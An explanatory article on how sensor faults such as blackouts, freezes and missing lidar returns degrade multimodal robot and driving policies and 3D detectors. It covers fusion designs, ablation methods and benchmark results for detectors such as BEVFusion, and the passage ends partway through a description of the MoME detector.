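# Sensor Loss and Missing Modalities in Learned Control with Several Sensors

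## Why losing one sensor can break a policy that uses several

Sensor loss happens when a sensor on a working machine stops supplying usable data. A cable comes loose, mud covers a lens, or a software driver hangs and keeps sending the same old image. Self-driving cars and many robots carry several kinds of sensor, and some use a learned controller, a neural network that turns all the readings into steering, braking or arm movements. When one sensor fails, the others can sometimes make up for the loss. But a system with one broken sensor can also do worse than a system that never had that sensor, largely because of how it combines its inputs.

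A sensor stream is the sequence of readings that one sensor, or one kind of sensor, produces over time. Much of the literature calls it a modality.

### What the sensors measure

Cameras are cheap, and their colour images are detailed enough to tell one kind of object from another, but depth has to be estimated from geometry. The review *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reports that glare, a low sun, condensation, raindrops on the lens and the low contrast of fog all degrade the image.

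Lidar measures distance by sending out laser light and detecting what returns, usually by timing a pulse's round trip. It produces a cloud of accurate 3D points, by day or night. Fog, rain and snow scatter the beam, and dirt or ice on the sensor's window blocks it. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, notes that dark and mirror-like objects also show up poorly.

Radar uses radio waves, typically at 77–79 GHz in cars, to estimate the range, speed and angle of objects. Darkness has little effect on it, and bad weather only slightly more. However, *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of sensor fusion for vehicles, rates its resolution below that of both cameras and lidar. Reflections from highly reflective surroundings can also make radar detect "ghost" objects that aren't there. Fog degrades cameras and lidar together, so a car with all three sensors may already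 be relying on its radar when the radar fails.

Robot arms and hands can also sense force and touch. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of 53 methods, found 18 that use a force/torque sensor at the wrist, 9 that measure torque at the joints and 27 that use tactile sensors, with some overlap. A wrist sensor measures the force and torque on the tool but not where the contact is. Estimating contact from joint torque requires an accurate model of the arm's dynamics. Tactile sensors locate contact, but only on the surface they cover.

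A touch sensor can also give wrong readings while it is still sending data. As *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out, touch sensors measure how a soft layer deforms, and software infers the contact from that. Soft layers creep, meaning they keep deforming slowly under a constant load. *OpenTac* (2026), which presents an open design for tactile skins, describes a test that pressed on one bump of the sensor for ten hours. The sensor's response to force rose gradually before it settled, so the paper recommends a warm-up period or relative readings. In *TacO* (2026), a benchmark of tactile sensors, one sensor's resting reading drifted over time, although the sensor was consistent during contact.

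Proprioception is a robot's measurement of its own state, such as joint angles, motor currents and wheel speed. Fog and darkness do not affect it, but it gives no direct information about where a cup is. It is less clear how much it reveals about contact. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) treats motor current as an effective signal of contact that needs no external force sensor. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, warn that on conventional industrial arms, friction and inertia in the gearboxes make motor current a poor estimate of external force. They can both be right, because motor current may show that the hand has touched something without reliably measuring how hard.

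### From readings to actions

A policy is the learned function that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, a human or another expert demonstrates the task, and the network learns to produce the expert's action from the readings that went with it. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts by trial and error and receives a numerical reward after each step, and training increases the expected sum of rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a network already trained on images and text. It takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs actions.

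Fusion is the step at which the network combines several streams into one representation. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, used a simple form of it for a simulated racing car. The inputs were 10 numbers describing the car's physical state, laser scans of 19 readings each and colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each stream passed through its own feature extractor, and the network joined the outputs end to end into one long vector, from which later layers computed steering and acceleration. When outputs are simply joined like this, nothing in the vector marks whether a number came from a working sensor or a dead one unless the designer adds a marker.

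The policy runs in a control loop that reads the sensors, computes an action, carries it out and repeats. According to Zhang and Deng, robot policies typically make 5–50 decisions per second. The policy usually outputs a target position, which a joint servo running at up to 1,000 cycles per second converts into motor torque. Many policies also output a chunk of future targets covering half a second to two seconds, which the robot executes without using new camera images. A camera fault early in a chunk therefore doesn't affect the rest of that chunk. If something disturbs the robot during that time, only the servo responds, and it keeps driving the joint toward the old targets.

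### Two sensors and one distance

Suppose a car measures the distance to an obstacle with a camera and a lidar. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent. The camera's error has a variance of 4 (in square metres, so a typical error of 2 m) and the lidar's a variance of 1. The weighted average with the smallest variance gives each sensor a weight proportional to one over its variance:

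- camera weight = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 0.2
- lidar weight = (1/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8
- fused variance = 1 / (1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8

The fused estimate is better than an estimate from either sensor alone. Psychologists use the same formulas to model how people combine their senses. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* applies them to sight and the sense of balance.

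If the obstacle is at 20 m, the camera reads 20, and the lidar fails and returns zero, the unchanged weights give an estimate of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0 = 4 m. The car brakes hard for an obstacle that is five times as far away as it estimates. The formula still gives a variance of 0.8, which implies a typical error of about 0.9 m, but the estimate is 16 m wrong. If the software drops the lidar and rescales the camera's weight to 1, which is called renormalising, the estimate is 20 m with a variance of 4, which is less precise than before the failure but still usable.

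A broken lidar doesn't always return zero. The table uses the same weights and a camera reading with no error.

| What the lidar does | True distance | Lidar reading | Fixed weights | Lidar left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| Returns zero | 20 m | 0 m | 4 m | 20 m |
| Returns its maximum range | 20 m | 100 m | 84 m | 20 m |
| Repeats an old reading | 10 m | 20 m | 18 m | 10 m |

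The zero causes needless braking. The maximum-range reading is more dangerous because it makes a blocked road look clear. Range sensors commonly reported "no return" as exactly this value, according to Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements*, a proposed convention for robot software. They reported an invalid measurement as a number outside the valid limits, such as the maximum plus one. Both values look like distances. The proposal replaces them with special floating-point values: plus infinity for no return, minus infinity for an object too close to measure, and NaN ("not a number") for an erroneous reading.

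Even a range check can miss a NaN reading, because less-than and greater-than comparisons with NaN are always false. Code that rejects only readings below the minimum or above the maximum will therefore accept NaN.

A second sensor provides redundancy only if the combining rule receives a signal that the first has been lost. Otherwise, the extra sensor is another source of error. Losing the better sensor does the most damage because the rule gives it the most weight. If the camera, which has less weight, had returned zero instead, the estimate would have been 16 m.

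This is an old problem outside robotics. Movellan and Mineiro (1998), in *Robust Sensor Fusion*, studied speech recognition from sound and lip video and named the problem "catastrophic fusion", meaning that the combined system does worse than one of its parts would alone. The standard rule scores each candidate word by the squared distance between the data and a stored prototype, divided by a fixed noise variance. A channel's influence on the decision therefore grows as its data move away from every prototype, so video gains influence as it becomes more corrupted. In their toy simulation, heavy contamination of the video pushed the fused result below that of audio alone. They then had the rule estimate the noise level from each new input, which amounts to comparing logarithms of distances. An outlying reading's influence then shrinks with distance, and with 100-dimensional data the fused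 result never fell below the best that audio alone could achieve.

A neural network's parameters are ordinarily trained while every sensor works, and they include no pair of weights that an engineer can look up and rescale. If one stream predicted the right action slightly better or more simply than the rest, training may have made the network depend on it so strongly that the policy fails without it, even though the other streams carry enough information. This over-reliance does occur in learned policies, and Liu and colleagues were referring to it when they wrote that sensor redundancy "can be a bane".

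### Why a closed loop makes it worse

In a moving machine, a wrong distance estimate changes what the machine does, which changes the next reading. With the lidar stuck at 20 m and a true distance of 10 m, the fused estimate is 18 m, an error of 8 m. The car therefore brakes little and drives on. At a true distance of 5 m, the estimate is still 17 m, so the car's own motion has increased the error to 12 m.

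Learned policies can also fail in situations that their training data rarely covers. *DART* (2017) describes an early self-driving car, trained by imitation, that steered toward the edge of the road and could not recover. A good human driver seldom goes near the edge, so demonstrations contain few examples of getting back. Researchers call this mismatch between the training data and the situations the policy encounters in use covariate shift.

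Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is on the expert's path, over a run of T steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be Tε. If instead one mistake carries the policy somewhere it cannot recover from, a mistake at step t also spoils the T − t steps that follow, and the expected number of bad steps is roughly T²ε/2. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is about 5 bad steps instead of 0.1. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the same T² growth for plain imitation.

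The best-known remedy is DAgger, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The policy acts, an expert labels the states it reached with the right actions, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. This brings the growth back to Tε. But the guarantee applies to the states visited during training runs. If every sensor works during those runs, the expert never labels the states that follow a lidar failure. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap because the policy learns from its own mistakes, but only those it makes with working sensors.

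Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, recorded this drift in two VLAs controlling a simulated arm. When the image from the wrist camera froze, the movement commands at first pointed in almost the same direction as they would have with a working camera. The median cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.99 to 1.00 over the first 20 steps, but between −0.10 and 0.07 by steps 50 to 79. Checking only the first second or so of commands would therefore have revealed almost nothing wrong.

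An open-loop test feeds recorded data to the policy and scores its outputs, which never affect the next reading. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the car or robot, in simulation or in the world, and so change what the sensors measure next. Errors can therefore build up from one step to the next only in a closed-loop test.

### Two meanings of "dropout"

The term "sensor dropout" has two meanings in this literature. Liu and colleagues use it for a training technique that removes whole sensor streams at random so that the policy learns to manage without them. They adapted it from ordinary Dropout, which switches off individual neurons. In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026), "sensor dropout" means the fault itself, a sensor that the experimenters disable in the middle of a run. Possenti and colleagues likewise count "LiDAR dropouts" among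 the faults. From here on, "sensor loss" means the fault and "dropout training" means the technique.

Possenti and colleagues start from the definitions of fault, error and failure in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a discrepancy between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. In the example above, the dead lidar is the fault, the reading of 0 m is the error, and the failure occurs when the car can no longer drive as intended. Possenti and colleagues extend "fault" to include weather and other outside causes that corrupt a reading, and that wider sense is the useful one here.

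Two common camera faults are blackouts, in which the policy receives an all-black image, and freezes, in which it keeps receiving the last image. A freeze is hard to detect from a single frame because each repeated image looks normal.

The most important distinction for the policy is whether a fault is flagged or silent. When a fault is flagged, the policy receives a signal reporting it, often an availability mask, which is a vector of ones and zeros that marks which streams are present. The navigation experiments that disabled a sensor mid-run used a per-pixel mask, removing the lost depth readings and setting the matching pixels of the mask to zero. A silent fault produces ordinary-looking data, like the lidar's 0 m. Good results on flagged faults are therefore weak evidence about silent ones, since the policy did not have to detect the fault.

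The comparisons repeatedly use retention, which is the score with a stream lost divided by the score with all streams present. A policy that falls from 90 to 45 and one that falls from 20 to 10 both have a retention of 0.5, so the ratio means little without the full score beside it.

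## Listing the faults and measuring what each one costs

An engineer who wants a policy to keep working when sensors fail needs to know which faults can occur and how much worse the policy performs under each. The engineer can list the faults by examining the hardware and the places where the machine works, but has to measure the drop in performance by experiment, because it depends on how the software combines the sensor readings.

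Many of the measurements below come from object detectors for cars. A detector takes in camera images and lidar points and outputs a labelled 3D box for each vehicle, pedestrian or other object. It doesn't choose actions, so it isn't a policy, but a driving policy may depend on its output.

### The faults

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) collected faults from real driving and traced them to causes such as damaged sensors, dirty lenses, vibration and overloaded cables. The table below starts from that list and adds blackout and noise. The last three columns describe the usual case, which may not match a particular machine.

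| Fault | What the policy receives | Typical cause | Flagged or silent | Brief or lasting | One sensor or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total absence | No data | Damaged sensor, loose cable | Usually flagged, since messages stop | Either | One, or all on the same power supply |
| Blackout | An all-black image | Covered lens, camera fault | Silent unless software checks brightness | Either | Usually one camera |
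| Freeze | The last image again | Hung driver, unstable computer | Silent unless software checks timestamps | From one frame to over a minute | One, or all on the same computer |
| Reduced field of view | Part of the scene | Dirt or ice on part of the sensor | Silent | Lasting | Usually one |
| Missing returns from objects | A scene with an object absent | Dark or wet surfaces | Silent | While the object is in view | Lidar, while cameras still see the object |
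| Delay | Correct data, too late | Overloaded cable or computer | Flagged if timestamps are accurate | Often brief and repeated | Often several |
| Noise | Data with random errors | Rain, interference | Silent | As long as the cause lasts | Several in bad weather |

Some of these entries depend on small software decisions. For example, a frozen camera feed is easy to spot if the driver stamps each image with its capture time, because the time stops advancing. If the driver uses the sending time instead, the old image looks new.

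Missing returns are harder to detect. In an example from the 2022 benchmark, two cars were parked side by side on a rainy day. A working lidar returned a normal point cloud from the white car and almost no points from the black one, and nothing in the data indicated that points were missing.

Two sensors can also be misaligned even when both work perfectly. Bumps and loose mountings shift a camera relative to the lidar, so the software attaches image features to the wrong 3D points. A 5° rotation, the largest in the benchmark, causes an error of about 1.7 m at a distance of 20 m.

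The last column matters for estimating how often a machine will lose two sensors together. Suppose a camera and a lidar are each unusable 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, both are unusable 0.01% of the time. If half of each sensor's bad time comes from the same fog, both are unusable at least 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times as often. The benchmark's software applies one fault at a time, so its scores don't measure performance when both sensors fail together.

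### When the scene causes the fault

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the reason why data are missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases:

- **Missing completely at random.** The chance of losing a reading is the same whatever the scene contains. A connector that fails from age comes close.
- **Missing at random.** The chance varies, but only with things that the remaining data record. A camera may fail more often at night, for example, while the clock still gives the time. The name is misleading, since the loss can depend heavily on the scene.
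- **Missing not at random.** The chance depends on the lost reading itself, even after the analyst has accounted for everything on record. For a car with only a lidar, the black car is an example. The lidar has no points from it because the car is dark, and nothing else records that it is dark. A working camera would record it and so could move the fault into the second group.

Most experiments remove a stream completely at random, which can make a policy look much safer than it is. Suppose a camera fails mostly in hard scenes, with low sun and road spray, and that these make up one scene in ten. Without the camera, the policy succeeds in 90% of easy scenes and 30% of hard ones. An experimenter who switches the camera off at random will measure a success rate of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. But if 80% of real camera failures happen in hard scenes, the success rate after a real failure is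 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%.

The fix is to measure easy and hard scenes separately and weight each result by how often the camera really fails in that kind of scene. This requires a log of real failures and a record of what made the scenes hard. Without that record, reweighting can't give the right number.

Random removal also prevents a policy from learning that sensor loss can signal a difficult scene. When low sun blinds a camera, for example, the loss is a hint that slowing down is wise.

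### What the policy receives in place of a lost stream

A network usually expects inputs of a fixed shape, so when a stream disappears the software must either fill the gap or let the network skip it. The options behave differently:

- **Zeros** are simple, but zero usually means something. Engineers often rescale inputs so that their average is zero, in which case a zero for a joint angle says that the joint is in its average position. It also matters where the zeros go, because a feature extractor will often turn an all-zero input into features that aren't zero.
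- **A black image** passes through the vision network as if it were a photograph of something black.
- **The last value** works for a moment and gets worse as the machine moves. The data are the same as in a freeze, but here the software knows how old the reading is and can tell the policy.
- **A learned token** is a vector that stands in for the missing stream and that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. Training has to include examples with the stream missing, or nothing will adjust the vector.
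- **Exclusion from attention** lets the network skip the stream.

The last option, masking, changes the attention step of a transformer, the kind of network inside most VLAs. A transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. For each token, the attention step computes a score sᵢ for every token i, converts the scores into weights exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), and takes the weighted average of the tokens' contents. Suppose two cameras supply 256 tokens each and one camera is black. Even if every black token scores 0 and every token from the working camera scores 1, the black tokens receive 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, of the weight. Masking sets the black tokens' scores to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and the other weights again add up to 1. This is the same renormalising that corrected the distance estimate when the lidar failed.

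Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *See What Matters*, measured how much it matters whether a lost camera's tokens are masked or its image is replaced with a black one. Their method, GridS, reduces the 256 tokens of each camera image to a small number, 16 in this test, by learning which points of the image to sample. They trained policies with a fixed camera that views the scene and a second camera on the robot's wrist, then tested them with the wrist camera alone on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms with four groups of tasks.

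| Success rate, wrist camera only | Ordinary model, masked | Ordinary model, black image | GridS, masked | GridS, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 66% | 62% | 92% | 82% |
| Object | 88% | 84% | 92% | 92% |
| Goal | 76% | 62% | 94% | 68% |
| Long | 30% | 18% | 70% | 44% |
| Average | 65% | 56.5% | 87% | 71.5% |

The policy and the lost camera are the same within each pair of columns, yet masking was better by an average of 8.5 points for the ordinary model and 15.5 for GridS. A result reported for only one way of representing the lost camera therefore depends on both the policy and the filler.

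Small differences in this table mean little. When Feng and colleagues reran GridS with 16 tokens and a black image for another experiment, they got 84.8% instead of 92% on Object and 50.8% instead of 44% on Long. A 4-point gap could therefore easily be noise, but the 26-point gaps for GridS on Goal and Long are too big to dismiss as noise.

An image can be masked only if the fault is flagged. When a blackout isn't flagged, the policy receives a black image. The difference in performance between these two conditions is a rough estimate of how much detecting a blackout would help. The estimate doesn't apply to a frozen image, which affects the robot's movements differently.

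### Removing streams one at a time and together

Ablation is the basic way to measure dependence on a stream. Researchers remove the stream, run the same scenes again and compute the retention. They can also estimate dependence from gradients and attention weights without removing anything, but ablation measures the loss of performance directly.

Removing one stream at a time can hide how much a policy depends on its sensors. For example, a policy might score 90 with everything working, 88 without its camera, 87 without its lidar and 20 without both. Each sensor looks dispensable when tested alone, but the policy needs at least one of them. With n streams, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to lose at least one and keep at least one. Three streams require 6 tests, but a car with six cameras and a lidar requires 126, so engineers with many sensors have to pick the combinations that a shared cable, computer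 or weather condition could cause.

Retention also leaves out something important. A low value might mean that the lost sensor carried information that no other sensor has, or it might mean over-reliance. To tell these apart, one trains a second policy on the remaining sensors alone, which shows what those sensors could support. The total loss then splits into two parts:

full score − score after the loss = (full score − score of the policy trained without the sensor) + (score of the policy trained without the sensor − score after the loss)

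The first part is the performance lost by having fewer sensors. The second is the performance lost by having trained with a sensor that later failed, and a large positive value indicates over-reliance on that sensor. The comparison is fair only if both policies have similar networks and training data.

A matched second policy is often missing, but other evidence can sometimes stand in for it. Feng and colleagues had no policy trained on the wrist camera alone, but GridS succeeded on 92% of the Spatial tasks with the scene camera masked, so the wrist view must contain enough information for at least that success rate. Missing information alone therefore can't explain the ordinary model's 66% on the same tasks. On Long, the 70% from GridS is only a lower bound on what a wrist camera could support, and nobody knows the actual limit.

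### What car detectors lose without lidar

The 2022 benchmark ran this kind of comparison on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras and a roof lidar. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Three of the detectors below use both cameras and lidar, CenterPoint uses only lidar, and DETR3D uses only cameras.

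| Detector | All its sensors | No lidar points | Front camera only, lidar working |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 0 | 31.6 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 0 | 17.5 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0 | 64.4 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 56.8 | 0 | 56.8 |
| DETR3D (cameras) | 34.9 | 34.9 | 3.3 |

Without lidar, all three fusion detectors found nothing, although their six cameras still worked and DETR3D scored 34.9 with cameras alone. TransFusion lost 66.9 points, 32.0 from having no lidar and 34.9 from relying on it too heavily. This split is approximate because DETR3D is a different network.

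A model that loses cameras can also do worse than one that never used them. When MVX-Net lost five of its six cameras, its score fell to 17.5, below the 56.8 that CenterPoint reached with no cameras at all. TransFusion's score barely changed after the same loss, but this is weak evidence of robustness because adding cameras had improved a related score by only 1.5 points.

The results were similar for missing returns, which the researchers simulated by deleting all the lidar points on each object with a probability of one half and leaving the images unchanged. CenterPoint's score halved, as expected for a detector that uses no cameras. TransFusion's fell from 66.9 to 34.6, so its cameras helped it detect almost none of the deleted objects, even though they were still visible in the images.

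*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* concludes that any fusion system that loses one sensor should do no worse than a system built for the other. None of the three fusion systems met this standard without lidar. Further training of MVX-Net on simulated faults raised its average score under camera faults from 44.3 to 49.1 but lowered its average under lidar faults from 26.4 to 24.6.

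In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested BEVFusion, a newer design than these detectors, on the same dataset. BEVFusion turns each sensor's data into a separate top-down map of the surroundings and then joins the maps. The researchers removed increasing shares of the lidar points without retraining the network.

| Lidar points removed | Lidar alone (mAP) | Lidar and clean cameras (mAP) |
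|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

Adding the cameras raised the score by 4 when the lidar was intact and by 16 when it had lost 90% of its points. The fused score of 50.1 is also well above the 35.6 that BEVFusion scored with cameras alone, so the fused model met the 2022 standard on this test. When Kumar and colleagues instead blurred parts of the camera images with patterns taken from dirty lenses, the fused score fell only to 65.7.

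The good lidar result depends on how the points went missing. Kumar and colleagues removed them uniformly at random, which is the easiest case in Rubin's classification. A tenth of the points, spread evenly, can still outline a nearby car. Fog thins distant returns first, and ice on the sensor can block a whole sector.

A different test of BEVFusion suggests that this matters a great deal. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores for several detectors on nuScenes-C, a version of the nuScenes dataset with simulated faults. With a reduced lidar field of view, BEVFusion scored 27.2, below its camera-only score of 35.6, so it would have done better with no lidar and a network trained for cameras. Thinning the lidar points evenly had hidden this over-reliance on lidar.

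### Reading MambaFusion's retention figures

Narayanan and colleagues used dropout training for MambaFusion, a newer camera and lidar detector, with a removal probability of 0.15. It performs far better after a total loss than the 2022 detectors did. The researchers report two scores, mAP and the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of detected objects.

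| Lost stream | NDS kept | mAP kept |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 87.9% | 85.2% |
| Lidar | 79.7% | 67.3% |

NDS looks better than mAP after the loss of lidar because half of the score measures errors only on objects that the detector found. A pedestrian it misses completely adds no position error. The 67.3% figure is therefore more useful for judging missed objects.

With all sensors, MambaFusion scored 77.9 NDS and 74.9 mAP. If the percentages refer to those scores, it kept about 50 mAP without any lidar, but it scored 46.0 when the lidar's field of view was only reduced. The partial fault was apparently more harmful than total loss, probably because training had included missing streams but not partly missing ones. An engineer who tests only total loss, assuming it is the worst case, would miss this.

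The figures warrant caution because Narayanan and colleagues give no scores for a matching detector trained on one sensor, so we can't tell how much of the loss is due to over-reliance. Their tables also give two different values for the complete model's average position error on the validation set, 0.618 m and 0.222 m.

They write that the detector preserves "essential safety margins", but a detection score can't show that. The score averages over thousands of objects in all directions up to 50 m away, and a parked truck behind the car counts as much as one blocking the lane ahead. The missing 20% might consist of distant objects that would never have affected the drive, or it might include a cyclist in the car's path. The test was also open-loop, so it didn't measure how missed detections would affect the driving.

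### Why training produces over-reliance

PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion score zero without lidar partly because of how their networks are laid out. PointAugmenting and MVX-Net attach image features to lidar points, so without points they cannot use the features. TransFusion proposes its initial boxes from lidar and then refines them with images, so without lidar it has no boxes to refine. More camera information would not have prevented the zero scores without a change in design.

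Training can produce the same dependence even when the layout treats the streams equally. The streams share one error signal, so if one stream learns faster early on, it reduces the error and leaves the others little to learn from.

A network might choose among ten classes by adding up the evidence from a camera and a lidar. With the usual loss, each update to the evidence for the correct class is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives that class. At the start p is about 0.1, so the factor is 0.9. Once the lidar side has learned enough to raise p to 0.95, the factor is 0.05. The camera side then gets updates 18 times smaller than at the start, even if it has learned nothing, because the network is already right.

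Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that training a network on several streams together can leave some of them unlearned. They wanted to explain why the best network trained on a single stream can beat one trained on all of them, as Wang and colleagues observed in 2020. The network in the 2022 proof has a one-layer feature extractor for each stream and adds the extractors' outputs. For small inputs x, each unit's activation function is proportional to x^q, where q is at least 3, so its slope is proportional to x^(q−1). With q = 3, if a feature produces twice as large an x in one unit as in another, the first unit receives four times the update. Small early differences between units therefore grow quickly.

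In the proof, training favours the stream that best matches its extractor's random starting weights, which is not necessarily the one that reduces the loss fastest. Neither stream in the model has to be easier to learn, so two training runs could end up relying on different sensors. Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier explanation, that training favours features that are easy to learn. Both explanations could hold in a real car, where lidar makes distance easier to learn and the random starting weights could decide between sensors that are more evenly matched.

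Their experiment on classifying products from images and text supports the main claim. They trained a network on both streams, then froze each feature extractor and tested it alone. For some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", the image extractor's accuracy dropped to zero, although a network trained only on images had recognised them. The images contained the information, but the image extractor had not learned to use it during joint training.

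The same check is useful for a robot. An engineer can freeze the camera extractor and train new final layers on top of it. If the resulting policy is good, the camera features are fine and only the original later layers fail to use them. If not, the extractor needs more training. It is unclear how far the theorem applies to robots, because it covers classification with very shallow extractors, and a policy trained by trial and error also affects the data it is trained on.

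### When to remove a sensor for good

Removing a sensor is sometimes a better remedy for over-reliance than getting the network to use every sensor properly. In imitation learning, a sensor's data can predict the expert's actions in the training set for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Imitation Learning*, call this problem "state over-specification". One of their examples is a robot that has only watched people cut apples with green-handled knives and may be unable to cut when the handle is another colour.

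Extra sensors reduced performance in several reported cases. In one, a robot arm succeeded less often when its policy received joint readings and hand velocities as well as the hand's position. In another, a driving policy that used only depth images did better in changed conditions than one that used both depth and colour.

The method gives each stream a switch that multiplies its features by one or zero. The search starts with every switch on and goes through the streams in turn. For each stream, it trains one policy with the switch on and another with it off, then keeps the setting with the lower error on demonstrations from a second environment. The second environment is needed because the misleading stream would still look helpful on data from the training environment, where all the knives have green handles.

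Colour images may look very different in the real world than in the simulation where a robot was trained, while depth and proprioception change less. The method can then learn to switch colour off. Hao and colleagues report that choosing streams this way improved performance by a factor of 5.6 in one of their test domains.

The search is practical for a few sensors. One pass over four streams takes eight training runs, while trying every combination takes fifteen. But changing one switch at a time can miss a pair of sensors that help only together. Low error on recorded demonstrations is also an imperfect guide, as Hao and colleagues point out, because a policy can match the expert's individual actions more closely than another policy and still drift further from the expert's path.

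A more serious objection for sensor loss is that the search compares policies only while all the sensors work, so it does not measure a sensor's value as a backup. If colour is slightly misleading under normal conditions but is the only input left when the depth camera fails, the method will still switch it off. The case for permanent removal is strong when the remaining sensors can do the task and cover for each other. Before removing a stream, an engineer should repeat the ablations without it and check that no likely single fault now makes the task fail.

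## Choosing how the sensor streams are combined

After deciding which sensors to keep, an engineer chooses where in the network to combine their data. This largely determines what the last layers receive after a sensor loss. Researchers have compared fusion designs most directly on car detectors.

The table lists six designs and takes lidar as the lost stream.

| Design | How it works | What the last layers receive without lidar |
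|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Joins the features of all streams end to end | Camera features, plus whatever filler replaces the lidar features |
| One stream queries another | Lidar points or lidar-based boxes select which image features to use | Nothing, because there are no queries |
| Separate streams on a shared grid | Turns each stream into a top-down map, then merges the maps | The camera map merged with an empty or meaningless lidar map |
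| Attention over tokens | Takes a weighted average of the tokens of all streams | Camera tokens alone, if the software excludes the lidar tokens |
| Reliability weighting | Multiplies each stream by an estimate of its reliability | Mostly camera features, if the estimate for lidar falls |
| Separate decoders and a router | Trains one decoder per stream and one for both, and picks among them | The output of the camera decoder, if the router picks it |

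Only the second design is certain to fail, and it caused the zero scores of PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion in the 2022 benchmark. In the other five, camera information can still reach the later layers, but it is of little use if those layers have never learned to work from it alone.

### BEVFusion: separate streams, shared final layers

Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, wanted a detector whose camera features don't depend on lidar at all. Another group released a detector with the same name that year, and its intact score of 68.5 mAP matches the BEVFusion that Kumar and colleagues tested. That one is called "BEVFusion (MIT)" below. The version by Liang and colleagues works like this:

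1. An image network extracts features from six camera images.
2. For each position in an image, the network estimates how likely each of a range of distances is. It uses these estimates to place the features in 3D, then flattens them into a top-down grid, known as a bird's-eye-view or BEV grid.
3. A separate network turns the lidar points into a grid of the same size.
4. The fusion step joins the two sets of features in each cell, and a convolution compresses the result. A further layer averages each feature over the whole grid, computes a weight between 0 and 1 for it from those averages, and multiplies the feature by that weight.
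5. A detection head turns the grid into boxes.

Liang and colleagues trained the two streams separately, then trained the whole detector for nine more epochs (passes through the data). In their main version, the camera stream alone scored 22.7 mAP, the lidar stream alone 64.9, and the two together 67.9.

They then simulated two lidar faults. In one, the lidar covered only part of the circle around the car. In the other, each object had a 50% chance of losing all its lidar points. They also fine-tuned detectors on these simulated faults.

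| Lidar fault (mAP) | Lidar alone | TransFusion, with cameras | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the front 180° | 27.8 | 31.1 | 46.4 |
| Covers the front 120° | 19.0 | 21.0 | 41.5 |
| Objects missing, ordinary training | 34.6 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| Objects missing, fine-tuned on the fault | not given | 37.2 | 50.3 |

The design accounts for only part of these large gains. Liang and colleagues report that BEVFusion improved on lidar alone by 15.7 points when objects were missing, with 6.2 points coming from adding the cameras and 9.5 from fine-tuning on the fault. Training on the fault mattered even more for the narrow field of view. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, ran the open-source BEVFusion on the 120° test and got 21.1, about half the published 41.5, most likely because their copy had not been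 trained on the fault.

Park and colleagues removed the lidar completely, which Liang and colleagues did not do, and BEVFusion scored 0.0. The camera map still reached the fusion step, and it contained useful information, since the camera stream had scored 22.7 with its own detection head. But the convolution, the feature weights and the final head had trained only on grids that contained lidar features. The total loss of 67.9 points therefore splits into roughly 45.2 from having only cameras and 22.7 from over-reliance on lidar.

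BEVFusion also depends on its cameras, though less than on its lidar. With all six cameras blacked out, its score fell to 56.2, well below the 64.9 its lidar stream scored alone. Liang and colleagues had tested only partial camera faults, such as losing five of the six cameras, and those scores stayed above 65.

### MoME: three decoders and a router

MoME, the detector that Park and colleagues built, gives each sensor its own path through the decoding stage. It starts from a set of object queries. Each query is a vector with a 3D position attached, and it stands for a possible object. A decoder is the part of a transformer that updates a query by attending to sensor tokens, after which a final layer predicts a class and a box. MoME has a lidar decoder, a camera decoder and a combined decoder. For each query, it does the following:

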